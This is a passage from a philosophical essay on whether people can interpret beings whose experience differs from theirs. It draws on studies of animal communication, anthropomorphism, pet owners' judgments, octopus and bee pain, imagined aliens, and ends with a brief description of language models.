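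They used the map to test whether the meaning of two calls together depended on the meanings of the parts, and found four such combinations. In the simplest kind, each part adds its own meaning, as in "blond dancer", which describes someone who is blond and a dancer. In three of the bonobo combinations, one call seemed to change the meaning of the other, as in "bad dancer", which describes someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who dances. Many linguists had thought that only humans combined meanings in this second way.

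The bonobo researchers watched what the callers did, and finding a pattern in sounds is much less informative without this. *AI Could Help Humans Understand Animals*, an article in Nautilus, reports that researchers have used AI to find what may be a "phonetic alphabet" in the clicks of sperm whales, but knowing an alphabet isn't enough to understand words. The program NatureLM-audio can identify the species and age group of an animal in a recording and the type of call it is making, but it can't translate a conversation between crows.

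The same article describes a study of elephants in Kenya that comes closer to showing what calls mean, and suggests that elephants may use something like names. Michael Pardo and colleagues analysed nearly 500 low-pitched calls, and their software identified which elephant a call was addressed to about three and a half times as often as expected by chance. They also played calls to 17 elephants, which came to the loudspeaker faster and answered sooner when the call had been addressed to them.

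Yossi Yovel, who studies bats, doubts how much these methods can reveal. He used AI to sort fruit bats' squeaks by context, but he had to choose the contexts himself and could think only of ones that people recognise, such as feeding, sleeping and mating. Bats might have others that no human would notice. This is a better reason for doubt than the strangeness of sonar. It concerns what bats do and care about, and a missing context should eventually show up as a group of calls that the labels don't predict.

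The philosopher Kristin Andrews is more optimistic. She told Nautilus that Nagel exaggerated the differences between bats and people and neglected the similarities. She says that people also differ from one another and still do "an okay job communicating". Nagel would probably accept most of this, since he thinks we can ascribe hunger and fear to a bat.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

All this work uses words such as "anger", "want" and "name", which people learned by talking about people. Critics say that using these words for animals attributes human feelings to them that the evidence does not support. Kennedy (1992) argued in *The New Anthropomorphism* that behaviourists had almost eliminated open anthropomorphism, but that a new kind had replaced it. This kind was harder to avoid because scientists slipped into it without noticing, even when they would reject it if asked. He thought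 his colleagues were making this mistake, without yet recognising it, when they attributed goal-directedness, cognition and suffering to animals.

Kennedy compared an animal to a heat-seeking missile. The missile moves as if it had the purpose its engineers built it for, but it has no purpose of its own. In the same way, natural selection could produce an animal that eats as if it wanted food. He recommended describing behaviour in technical language that never mentions an inner life.

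The comparison shows that something can look purposeful without having a purpose, but *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (Karlsson, 2012) points out that it doesn't show that animals are like this. Kennedy moves from saying that animals are like machines in one respect to treating them as machines. Karlsson also discusses Eileen Crist, who argues that technical language is no more neutral than ordinary language, because it makes animals look like mechanisms before anyone has shown that they are. A practical objection comes from the Yerkes study, where researchers tried something close to Kennedy's remedy for two years, and it left out what people needed to know to handle the chimpanzees.

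The psychologist Clive Wynne, another critic, argues in *What are Animals?* (2007) that even careful anthropomorphism has no place in science. Many dog owners come home to find something broken and the dog crouching, and conclude that it feels remorse. Wynne says this names the behavior without explaining it. He suggests that the dog has learned to associate broken objects with punishment. He has noticed that puppies don't crouch beside damage until someone has scolded them for it, and that a sensitive dog may crouch even when its owner knows the dog didn't cause the damage.

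These are good observations, and they make the simpler explanation more likely. But they also undermine Wynne's claim that remorse is not a testable hypothesis. If a dog crouches because it regrets what it did, it should not crouch over a vase that the cat knocked down. Wynne has therefore tested the idea of remorse, at least informally, and found evidence against it.

In *Critical Anthropomorphism, Uncritical Anthropocentrism, and Naïve Nominalism*, Burghardt (2007) replies that calling the broken vase a "conditioned stimulus" is also just naming it until somebody does the experiment. He defends "critical anthropomorphism", in which a researcher learns as much as possible about a species' senses, body and way of life, asks what she would do in the animal's situation, and then tests the answer. He thinks critics should judge the tests and the explanations, not where the hypotheses came from.

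He also describes the opposite mistake, "anthropomorphism by omission", in which researchers forget that an animal may perceive the world differently from them. For example, the grunts of vervet monkeys all sound much the same to people, so researchers assumed that they carried no particular meaning. Cheney and Seyfarth then found that the monkeys distinguished four different signals. The earlier researchers had not attributed human feelings to the monkeys, but they had assumed that monkeys hear the grunts as people do.

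In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) called blindness to the ways animals resemble us "anthropodenial". One of his examples is a chimpanzee called Georgia, who often filled her mouth with water from a tap when she saw visitors coming. She then mingled with the other chimpanzees, waiting for minutes if necessary, until the visitors were close enough to spray. Once, when de Waal pointed at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her, she stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest.

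De Waal thinks Georgia realised that he knew what she was up to. But she could also have learned that people who stare and point don't shriek when they get wet, and lost interest without thinking about what anyone knew. These explanations correspond to two of Dennett's levels, and one incident can't show which is right. De Waal agrees that such stories are only a starting point. He thinks anthropomorphism should be used to find ideas to test, and that an observer has to know the species. A newcomer might think a rhesus monkey baring its teeth is delighted, but primatologists know that it is intimidated.

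De Waal also argues that if two closely related species act the same way, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible. An article in The Scientist, *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, objects that he treats the continuity between human and animal minds as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. His argument also weakens as species become more distantly related. It supports some claims about chimpanzees, few about bees, and would support none about a being that had evolved elsewhere. De Waal accepts part of this, since he thinks we can barely imagine the world of a star-nosed mole, which feels its way through mud with 22 tentacles around its nostrils.

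Some of the dispute arises because people use "anthropomorphism" in different senses. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* points out that it can mean an unjustified attribution, a bias in people's thinking, or a method of generating hypotheses. Wynne attacks the bias and Burghardt defends the method, so both could be right. The opposite of unjustified attribution is "anthropectomy", which means wrongly denying that an animal has a human trait.

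Researchers usually design experiments to guard against only one of these errors. Andrews and Huss explain in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that researchers generally start by assuming the animal lacks the trait, and give up this assumption only if the results would be unlikely if it were true. Suppose a test wrongly credits an ability to 5% of the animals that lack it, but misses it in 40% of the animals that have it. A pass is then fairly good evidence for the ability, while a failure is weak evidence against it. A researcher who treats the two as equally informative will underestimate many animals. In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, Andrews and Huss (2014) argue that proper use of the statistics doesn't cause this bias. They add that psychologists' habit of preferring a missed ability to a false discovery doesn't justify guarding more against one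 kind of error about animals than the other.

Comparative psychologists also learn to avoid warm relationships with the animals they study, a rule that Andrews (2020) examines in *How to Study Animal Minds*. The Yerkes staff could interpret Bimba because they had lived alongside her for years, but their affection may have made them remember her attacks as more provoked than they were. Writing the attacks down corrected the mistake without requiring anyone to stop being fond of her.

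Wynne's main objection to mental terms is that they refer to causes that are private and not physical. Hebb's use of emotion words avoids this objection, because by an emotion he means a state of the nervous system that anyone can infer from behaviour. He also thought that many of the distinctions between the traditional emotion words would turn out to be meaningless, and guessed that there might be as few as three basic kinds of emotional behaviour: attack, flight and friendly approach.

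### What an animal will work for

Hebb's definition does not help someone who wants to know whether a caged animal suffers. Researchers who study animal welfare cannot leave feelings out, so they often begin by measuring how much an animal wants something. A choice between two things does not show this, because someone who always picks tea over coffee might not mind having neither.

In 2001 Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough published a study of 16 mink from fur farms. Each mink could leave its cage through weighted doors to reach seven compartments. One was empty, and the others held such things as a pool of water, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys and a second nest. The researchers gradually increased the weights, up to 1.25 kg. If a mink stops visiting the tunnel when the doors get heavier but keeps visiting the pool, the pool matters more to it, just as people who keep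 buying bread but give up cake when both double in price probably need the bread more.

The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose about as much as it did after a day without food. The mink still wanted to swim even though breeders had kept mink on farms for some 70 generations.

The test gives an interpreter something close to the numbers in Lewis's calculation, because it measures the strength of a desire by how much effort an animal will make to satisfy it. The test would also work on a being with much stranger senses than a mink's, if researchers could find out what the being could detect and what counted as effort for it.

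High cortisol does not always mean that the mink are distressed, because cortisol also rises during exercise and mating. Strong desire doesn't guarantee pleasure either. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine in part of the brain will not seek food, but still lick their lips as usual when someone puts sugar in their mouths. This suggests that wanting a thing and enjoying it can occur separately, although the rats' pleasure is itself inferred from their behaviour.

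Donald Griffin, the co-discoverer of bat sonar, proposed in *The Question of Animal Awareness* (1976) that researchers might establish two-way communication with the animals they study. Jamieson and Bekoff object that he made the task impossible by assuming that minds are only loosely connected to behaviour. If two animals could behave identically while only one of them felt anything, an observer could not tell from any signal which one it was. Jamieson and Bekoff deny that the minds of animals or people are so loosely connected to behaviour.

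This seems right about most beliefs and desires, and about emotions in Hebb's sense. It is less convincing about phenomenal character. If Ben sees green where Ana sees red, his behaviour need not show it, so at least some of what experience is like may vary while behaviour stays the same. Ethologists' methods are therefore much better for finding out what an animal wants than how it feels to get it. A mink that forces open a heavy door to reach water may love swimming, or it may be relieving an itch or a restlessness that builds up when it stays dry. Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by treating the itch and seeing whether the mink still pushed. If it did, they would know a little more about why it swims, but not how the water feels to it.

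## How well pet owners and other untrained people read animals

The staff at Yerkes had watched their chimpanzees every day for years and kept written records. Most people who interpret animals have done neither. A dog owner may never write down what she expects her dog to do, and a zoo visitor may look at a tiger for only two minutes. If such people often get animals right without training, and without knowing what the animals' experience is like, that counts against step 4 of the argument. Their mistakes also matter, because they might come from not knowing what the animal's experience is like or from something more ordinary.

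### What a score means

To test whether people read an animal correctly, a researcher needs an independent way to know the right answer. If a listener says that a dog is barking at a stranger, the researcher has to know whether a stranger was there. The researcher also has to know how often people would be right by guessing, which is 25% of the time with four possible answers.

A score of 50% on a test with four options per question shows real but limited skill. If people know some of the answers and guess the rest, someone who knows a third of them will guess about a quarter of the others correctly and score 50%. With only two options, the same person would score about 67%. The two scores therefore show about the same skill, although 67% sounds much better.

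"Better than chance" can also mean only slightly better. If thousands of people take a test with four options per question, even an average score of 26% may be too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck.

### Barks, growls and meows

In 2005 Péter Pongrácz and colleagues played recorded barks to 36 people in Hungary and asked them to choose among six situations, such as being left alone, meeting a stranger or playing. The listeners were right about 40% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. People who owned dogs of the same breed as the recorded dogs did about as well as people with no dog. In *Humans' ability to assess emotion in dog barks* (2021), Silva, Faragó and colleagues repeated the experiment in Portugal and found that both owners and non-owners gave ratings that fit the situations the barks came from.

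Growls seemed harder to interpret at first, because people in earlier experiments, who heard only single growls, could not tell playful ones from threatening ones. In *Dog growls express various contextual and affective content for human listeners*, Faragó, Takács and colleagues (2017) instead played whole bouts of growling from dogs that were guarding food, threatening a stranger or playing. Listeners chose the right situation 63% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The rhythm of the growls, which a single growl lacks, helped them.

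People do worse with cats. Nicholas Nicastro and Michael Owren, in *Classification of domestic cat (Felis catus) vocalizations* (2003), recorded meows from 12 cats in five situations. Listeners classified the meows only modestly better than chance. They did better with a series of meows than with one, and people who had lived with cats did better on single meows than people who had not. *What's in a Meow?* used three situations (waiting for food, being brushed and being alone in a strange place) and also found that people had a limited ability to tell the meows apart. Researchers had already shown that measurements of the sound could distinguish these meows, so the listeners missed information that was in the sound.

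A cat and its owner may also develop signals that nobody else knows. In 2015 Sarah Ellis and colleagues found that owners were better at matching calls to situations when the calls came from their own cat than from an unfamiliar one. An owner who knows that a particular drawn-out meow means the bedroom door is shut may have learned something that is true only of that cat.

People can recognise information in the calls of much less familiar animals, though it is much less specific. Filippi, Congdon and colleagues (2017), in *Humans recognize emotional arousal in vocalizations across all classes of terrestrial vertebrates*, studied arousal, which ranges from very subdued to very excited. They played 90 pairs of calls to 75 native speakers of English, German or Mandarin, with both calls in a pair coming from the same animal, and asked which call expressed more arousal. The nine species included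 a tree frog, an alligator, a raven and an elephant.

The researchers had separate evidence of arousal for each species. For elephants, it included secretions from glands on the sides of the head and movements of the ears and tail. For Barbary macaques, it was how recently something had disturbed them. Listeners identified the more aroused calls in all nine species, relying mainly on pitch and on how much of the sound's energy was at high frequencies. *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations* gives the likely reason, which is that arousal tenses the muscles of the vocal folds and makes the folds vibrate faster in many species, including humans.

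However, all the calls came from unpleasant or competitive situations, so the experiment does not show that people can tell a frightened alligator from a contented one.

### Ape gestures and silent films

In *Towards a great ape dictionary*, Graham and Hobaiter (2023) tested whether the public could understand gestures that chimpanzees and bonobos make to each other. They analysed the answers of 5,656 people with no experience of working with primates. Each person watched 20 short videos and chose one of four possible meanings for each, such as "Groom me" or "Climb on my back".

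The researchers had determined the correct answers by watching what made an ape stop gesturing. If an ape scratches itself loudly and at length, and stops once another ape starts to groom it, the scratch presumably meant "Groom me". The videos ended before the other ape responded, so viewers could not see the answer.

Viewers chose correctly 52.1% of the time, and 57.3% if they also read a line about what the apes had been doing. Assuming, for simplicity, that people either know an answer or guess, they knew a little over a third of the answers without that line. They did better than chance on nine of the ten gestures. The exception was shaking an object, which can be a request for sex or grooming, or a demand to move away.

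Graham and Hobaiter suggest that humans may have inherited an understanding of these gestures from an ancestor we share with the other apes. But they accept that people might instead work out the meanings, either because we have similar bodies and social goals or because some gestures look like the action being requested, such as pushing another ape in the direction it should move.

Visitors to Helsinki's zoo found emotions harder to judge. In *Human recognition of emotional valence and arousal of zoo animals*, Hiisivuori, Telkänranta and colleagues showed 1,082 visitors silent clips of Barbary macaques, Siberian tigers and markhors (wild goats). The visitors judged whether each animal's state was positive or negative and whether its arousal was high or low. They were right about arousal 67% of the time, but right about positive or negative only 55% of the time, where chance was 50%.

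Accuracy varied widely between species. By the researchers' estimates, visitors had an 82% chance of correctly telling positive from negative in macaques and a 68% chance in markhors, but only a 23% chance in tigers, and owning a cat did not help. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the visitors were systematically mistaking something about the tigers for its opposite.

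The particular clips, rather than tigers in general, may have misled people. Each visitor saw one of three sets, and accuracy at telling positive from negative ranged from 39% on one set to 74% on another. Visitors also tended to rate an animal that was standing still as calm, even a tiger frightened by another animal.

### The guilty look

Owners ought to read their own dogs best in situations they have seen many times. One such situation is the scene Wynne described, in which an owner comes home to damage, perhaps a chewed shoe, and takes the dog's guilty look for remorse.

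In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 dogs and their owners. The owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then either gave the dog the treat or took it away, and told the owner, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had eaten it. Owners scolded their dog if they believed it had disobeyed and greeted it warmly if they didn't. Because of the false reports, they scolded some dogs that hadn't eaten the treat and warmly greeted some that had.

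Dogs that had eaten the treat did not show the look more than dogs that had obeyed, which suggests that the look did not come from knowing about a misdeed. Dogs showed it more when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and scolding had the strongest effect on the dogs that had obeyed.

A dog that takes a treat from someone's hand may not think it is breaking a rule, so this experiment alone is inconclusive. In 2012, the ethologist Julie Hecht ran another with Ádám Miklósi and Márta Gácsi, in which dogs had the chance to eat forbidden food. Owners could not tell from the dog's behaviour alone whether it had eaten the food while they were away.

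Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced*, tested whether the sight of the evidence prompts the look. They varied whether the dog had eaten the food and, separately, whether food was in view when the owner came back. Neither affected how the dogs greeted their owners, and the owners again did no better than chance at telling whether the dog had eaten the food.

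According to *Owners' Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats*, a lowered head, a contracted body and averted eyes are typical of a fearful or submissive dog. An owner who mistakes these signs for guilt may scold the dog and make it more afraid. She can still predict its behavior quite well, because a dog will cringe when she shouts whether it fears her anger or regrets damaging a shoe. The being at the grain shed posed the same problem, since it might have come for warmth instead of grain. Horowitz separated guilt from fear by having owners scold innocent dogs, and she did not need to know what either feels like to a dog.

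The experiments show that owners were wrong to treat the look as a sign of a misdeed. They don't show that dogs never feel guilt. A dog could feel guilty and show it in a way nobody has noticed, or not show it at all.

### The same dog with a leash and with a vacuum cleaner

Holly Molinaro and Wynne published two experiments in 2025 on how people judge a dog's mood. According to Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*, Molinaro filmed her father with his dog Oliver, a 14-year-old pointer-beagle mix. She filmed them in situations meant to be pleasant for Oliver, such as play or praise, and in others meant to be unpleasant, such as a reprimand or the presence of a cat.

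In the first experiment, 400 students watched the clips. When they could see the whole scene, they rated Oliver as happier in the pleasant situations. When Molinaro replaced everything except Oliver with a black background, their average ratings no longer distinguished the pleasant situations from the unpleasant ones.

For the second experiment, she edited the films so that Oliver seemed to be reacting to something else. In one, he appeared to be looking at a toy when he was really reacting to a vacuum cleaner. Another 513 people rated these films, and on average they based their ratings on the surroundings. Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) reports that people who saw Oliver with a vacuum cleaner called him agitated, while people who saw the same movements with a leash called him happy and calm. Yet most participants said they were judging the dog's behaviour,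 according to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*.

The dog researcher Zsófia Virányi objected in Science News that the experiments show only how well people read one dog, Oliver, in these situations. She added that floppy-eared dogs like him are much harder to read than dogs with pointed, mobile ears. This is a serious limitation, because another dog might have made its feelings about the vacuum cleaner obvious even against a black background.

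Going by the surroundings is also reasonable. People do the same with human faces, and may see disgust in an expression next to a dirty nappy and sadness in the same expression in a graveyard. Davidson's interpreter is supposed to consider what in the surroundings is causing the speaker's beliefs. Outside a laboratory, a dog that seems to be looking at a leash usually is, and most dogs like walks. The habit fails when the real cause is out of sight. For example, a dog with a painful tooth may look content because it is lying in the sun next to its favourite toy.

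### What people go by

Knowing an individual animal helps less than owners might expect. It seems to help with cats, whose calls may be partly specific to each cat and its owner, but dog owners could not tell from their own dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food. Owners usually discover misbehavior from physical evidence, such as a chewed shoe, so they get little practice at detecting it from the dog's behavior.

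Experience with many dogs is more useful, at least for fear. In *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012) asked 2,163 people to judge videos of dogs that experts had classified as happy or fearful. People at every level of experience recognised the happy dogs at least 90% of the time. But people who had never lived with a dog recognised the fearful dogs only about 30% of the time, compared with over 70% for professionals. More experienced people were more likely to report looking at the dogs' ears.

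According to Faunalytics, however, people in Molinaro and Wynne's study who had more experience of dogs were *less* likely to identify negative states. The two results may not conflict, because students who grew up with a friendly family dog haven't had the kind of experience a trainer gets from handling frightened dogs. Oliver's ears would also have been little use to either group.

Shared signals explain much of the success with sounds. In 2010, Csaba Molnár and colleagues played barks to people blind from birth who had never owned a dog. These listeners sorted the barks accurately and rated the emotions in them much as sighted people did, so they can't have relied on memories of what a barking dog looks like. In 2008, Molnár's group trained a computer program to sort barks into six situations. It got 43% right, about the same as the Hungarian listeners.

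The program is also the clearest evidence about whether people need to know what an animal's experience is like to interpret it. It had no experience to draw on and matched human listeners by measuring sounds. Human listeners might work differently. Perhaps they hear a high, fast bark, remember how their own voice rises in a panic, and imagine that the dog feels the same way. But they would then be using knowledge of human panic, which would help only because dogs' voices rise too. Nobody in these experiments knew what it is like to be a dog or an alligator, and people's scores ranged from far below chance to far above it. Since this ignorance was the same throughout, it can't explain why people did much better in some tests than in others.

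### Theories about one's own pet

Owners also interpret what they see through their own theories about animals. The sociologist Krzysztof Konecki (2007), in *Animals & People*, distinguished four ways in which owners think about a pet. They may say that it behaves as all animals do, that all animals think and suffer much as people do, that their own pet is exceptional but still only an animal, or that it is exceptional and behaves like a human. Konecki argues that owners switch freely between these views, depending on what the pet has just done.

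Konecki's main example is Konrad Lorenz's popular book *Man Meets Dog*. Lorenz despised "sentimental" anthropomorphism, but Konecki finds that he slipped into describing his own pets in human terms. Even when Lorenz explained dogs' loyalty biologically, as a wild pup's tie to its mother and a pack member's tie to its leader, he called it "fidelity", a word from human morality.

A pet owner who changes her theory of her dog to fit whatever it does can never be proved wrong. If the dog comes when she calls, she can say it is devoted to her, and if it chases a squirrel instead, she can say it is just behaving as dogs do. To test whether she understands the dog, she has to predict which it will do before she calls.

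Other sociologists think that owners' accounts deserve more credit. In the same volume, Leslie Irvine describes research on dogs and their owners by Clinton Sanders, who concluded that dogs can define a situation and act on a plan. Irvine's own example is her dog Skipper, who fetched sticks from a creek but disliked swimming. When the current carried one stick towards deep water with a steep bank, Skipper explored further downstream, found a gently sloping bank, and waited there for the stick.

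Irvine accepts that there could be many explanations, but thinks one of them must be that Skipper has some understanding of cause and effect. Skipper might instead have been looking for an easy way into the water and been lucky. Irvine could test this by throwing sticks into an unfamiliar creek. If Skipper expects the current to bring the stick to him, he should wait downstream of where it landed, even if the bank upstream is just as easy to enter the water from.

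The sociologist Colin Jerolmack, whom Irvine criticises, wants researchers to drop "unverifiable speculations about the inner lives of animals" and study what animals mean to people instead. That seems too pessimistic about Skipper, because his expectations about a stick are part of his inner life and are easy to test.

### When the right answer is a feeling

Researchers can't check what a dog feels as directly as they can watch whether it eats a treat. In *The Role of Experience in the Human Perception of Emotion in Dogs*, Wan based the right answers on experts' ratings. Eight behavioural experts rated 30 videos, and she chose 16 of them according to the emotion shown and how far the experts agreed. A high score therefore shows that a person sees dogs as experts do. Experts have watched far more dogs than most people, but they are also human and could all be making the same mistake.

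The same is true of the tigers. Hiisivuori and colleagues relied on an expert who judged each clip by the species' known signs of emotion and the situation in which it was filmed. If the expert misjudged some of the tigers, the visitors were less wrong than their 23% suggests. Molinaro and Wynne did not try to establish what Oliver felt. They chose situations they believed would please or upset him, but some dogs seem to enjoy barking at a vacuum cleaner.

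A study of a police dog's face shows how hard it can be to tell whether viewers or researchers are mistaken about what an animal feels. *Humans Process Dog and Human Facial Affect in Similar Ways* describes how the dog was photographed while his handler showed him objects or said things meant to evoke six emotions. The researchers also photographed him sitting with nothing happening, as a neutral comparison. Untrained viewers thought he looked just as happy in the neutral photographs as in the happy ones. They may have misread a blank face, or he may have been happy to sit there.

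To help decide this, the researchers could see whether he stayed when he was free to leave, measure his stress hormones, or check whether he later went back to that spot by choice. All of these would be evidence about changes in his body and behaviour. *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* counts such changes, which researchers can record in any animal, as the measurable part of an emotion. It treats the conscious feeling as a further part, which researchers can quantify only in humans.

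So people can correct their mistakes about an animal without knowing what its experience is like. As with the mink, though, this works better for what the animal wants or expects than for how good or bad something feels. An owner who believes her dog is miserable whenever she packs a suitcase can check whether he stops eating, and whether he also does so when she packs in secret. But if he minds the suitcase only half as much as she thinks, she may never find out.

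## Beings with which we share less: invertebrates, imagined aliens and language models

An owner who checks whether her dog has stopped eating is relying on a trait they share, since people also lose their appetite when upset. Dogs, chimpanzees and mink are mammals. They get hungry and cold, look after their young, and have brains with the same basic plan as ours. The success of pet owners and ethologists may therefore show only that we can interpret beings that are much like us. This is the main objection to using animals as evidence against step 4, the claim that we could not interpret a being with very different experience.

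*Uncharted waters*, an essay on consciousness in animals and AI systems, lists three similarities that help us judge what an animal might be experiencing: many animals have brain structures comparable to ours, move around among rocks, plants and other animals as we do, and need food and safety. These similarities help less with animals more distantly related to us, and even less with AI systems.

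The objection is right that interpreters rely on likeness, but sharing a need with an animal is different from sharing its experience. To understand why a dog is nosing an empty water bowl on a hot day, its owner has to know that dogs need water, but not how thirst feels to a dog. Other mammals probably resemble us in both their needs and their experience, though, so it is hard to tell which resemblance the owner relies on. Beings that share less with us are a better test of whether interpretation depends on shared experience.

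### Distant relatives with the same needs

Humans and octopuses last had a common ancestor more than 500 million years ago. That ancestor, probably a small, worm-like animal, was also our last common ancestor with bees, so an octopus is more closely related to a bee than to us. An octopus has so many of its neurons in its arms that, according to *Uncharted waters*, some people wonder whether its experience is unified. We can also misread its gestures. A person who stretches out may want a nap, but an octopus that does so may feel threatened and be trying to look bigger.

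The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes an experiment on pain in octopuses that Robyn Crook published in 2021. Crook injected some octopuses in one arm with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and others with harmless salt water. The octopuses given acid groomed the injection site and learned to avoid the chamber they associated with the injection. They also came to prefer a chamber paired with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, while the octopuses given salt water did not. This suggests that the octopuses given acid found lidocaine rewarding because it relieved their pain.

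The review also reports a criticism by Schnell and colleagues that no group of octopuses received the acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Such a group might also have come to prefer the second chamber, perhaps because the effects of the acid were already fading by then. Researchers could help settle this by adding the missing group, without needing to know what a sore arm is like for an octopus.

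*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) describes older experiments in which researchers cut octopuses' optic nerves, so that the animals had to tell two objects apart by touching them with one arm. One object brought a piece of sardine and the other a mild electric shock. Within a few trials, the octopuses were passing the rewarded object towards their mouths and pushing the other away. Octopuses without the upper part of the brain never learned to reject the object that shocked them. This does not show that the upper part of the brain produces pain, because an octopus that felt every shock but could not remember which object had caused it would behave in the same way.

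The octopuses with whole brains are easy to interpret. They want sardine, and they expect a shock from one of the objects. It is much harder to establish that the shock hurts. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (2022) describes evidence that would support this, such as an animal protecting a wound, dosing itself with painkillers or making sacrifices to get them. But pain has an emotional side as well as a sensory one, and the article concludes that nobody can prove absolutely that a non-human animal feels it.

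If an octopus's experience is not unified, an arm might act on information that the rest of the animal lacks. An interpreter who says "The octopus wants the crab" might then be right only about the arm that is holding it. But an observer can find out how far the arms share information with the rest of the body. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to reach through a transparent maze with one arm, towards a target they could see. Part of the route was out of the water, so the arm could not find its way by taste. Most of the octopuses learned to do it, which shows that what the eyes see can guide an arm, but not whether an octopus has one stream of experience or nine.

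Bees have much smaller brains than octopuses, but they also weigh what they want against what they avoid. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered bumblebees sugar solution from feeders of different colours, some of them heated to 55 °C. When the unheated feeders held plenty of sugar, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the researchers reduced the sugar in the unheated feeders, the bees fed more from the hot ones. The bees chose by the colours they had learned, so they were not just reacting to heat on contact.

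Like the weighted doors in the mink study, this lets an interpreter measure one desire against another. If a bee visits a heated feeder with 40% sugar as often as an unheated one with 20%, avoiding the heat is worth about as much to that bee as the extra sugar.

Honeybees make similar trade-offs on behalf of their colony. According to *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017), Asian honeybees weigh the quality of food against the danger from predators. A honeybee attacked at a feeding place will signal other bees to stop dancing to advertise it, and Asian honeybees adjust these signals to how serious the threat seems. Anyone who knows that bees need food and that predators eat bees can make sense of this. But bees lack some of the signs of pain we look for in mammals. As of 2017, nobody had reported a bee spending a long time grooming an injured part of its body,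 as the octopuses did.

Researchers still disagree about what to call some of the states they find in bees. In one set of experiments, bumblebees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar were more willing to try an ambiguous option, as if they were in a good mood. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) suggests that the sugar may simply have made them more motivated to feed. If so, they should be no bolder when no food is available, whereas a good mood might make them less wary in general.

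Shared ancestry does little to explain why people can interpret octopuses and bees, since our last common ancestor with them did not solve mazes as octopuses do or dance as bees do. It helps that all animals have bodies they must feed and keep from harm. This answers the part of the objection about ancestry and brains, but not the part about needs. It also doesn't completely separate needs from experience, because if William James was right that feelings evolved to match what helps and harms an animal, beings with needs like ours may also have some feelings like ours.

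### When the needs differ too

Imagined aliens can share less with us than any animal does. Nagel thought that even a word as general as "hunger" would probably not fit some of them. An interpreter can follow Hebb's approach to chimpanzees and use "hunger" for a state that makes the alien look for food, even if that state feels like nothing we have ever felt. She has a bigger problem if the alien doesn't need food, because Dennett's method starts by assuming that a being wants things like food, comfort and survival.

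Suppose a being draws all its energy from the air, heals instantly and lives alone. It spends its days carrying flat stones into the shade. The interpreter cannot begin by attributing hunger or fear to it, but she can put a stone back in the sun and see whether the being fetches it. She can also build a fence to see whether it finds a way round, and move the shade with a screen. If the being adapts to each change and stops when every stone is out of the sun, she can say that it wants the stones in the shade. If it returns to where it left a stone to look for it, she can say that it believes the stone is still there.

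She is using a principle that Chalmers discusses in connection with AI. The principle is roughly that a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers expects even a system with a very unfamiliar psychology to obey some version of this principle, because the principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. It doesn't involve needs or feelings.

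The interpreter may never find out why the being cares about stones. She is still better off than the customers of the salesman who put a bag over his head, because they could not see anything he was trying to achieve. Shared needs help an interpreter make good first guesses, and an interpreter without shared needs has to watch for much longer. But she could make no progress if nothing the being did seemed directed at anything.

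Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as that of a human society but makes no sense to us. We cannot conceive of a way to meet it in a shared world of objects. Shanahan maps possible minds by their human-likeness and their capacity for consciousness. A brick scores very low on both. The region for highly conscious beings that are not at all human-like is empty, and Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability".

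Shanahan, drawing on Wittgenstein, thinks it is a mistake to say that the entity might be conscious for all we know. People learned to use words like "conscious" by living with one another in a shared world, and these words don't apply to something we could never get to know. The entity belongs next to the brick on the map, if it belongs there at all.

Nagel's Martians are a good reason to doubt this. If they found human behaviour completely inscrutable and classed us with bricks, we would know that they had missed the fact that we have experiences. Shanahan could reply that the Martians would be right about their own word, and that only our word "conscious" applies to us, but they would still have missed that fact, whatever word they used.

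Even if Shanahan is right, the void does not support step 4. Step 4 starts with a being whose experience is very different from ours and concludes that we could not interpret it, whereas Shanahan starts with an entity we cannot interpret and concludes that we cannot call it conscious. We cannot interpret that entity because we have no way to interact with it, and nothing in the example suggests that strange experience is the cause.

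A being that evolved is unlikely to be impossible to interpret. It has to get energy and survive long enough to reproduce, and those needs give an interpreter a place to start. Something that people built might not have them.

### Words without a body

A language model, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Unlike an octopus, it shares our words but not our needs or our evolutionary history. Shanahan considers such systems more exotic than a cat, an octopus or a bee, because those animals have bodies and are related to us. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, adds that language models lack drives such as hunger and thirst, which move animals to act.

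Language models also relate to time differently from animals. A model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its operators could pause it for a year between two tokens without changing the reply. A mouse running from a cat, by contrast, has to react quickly enough to escape.

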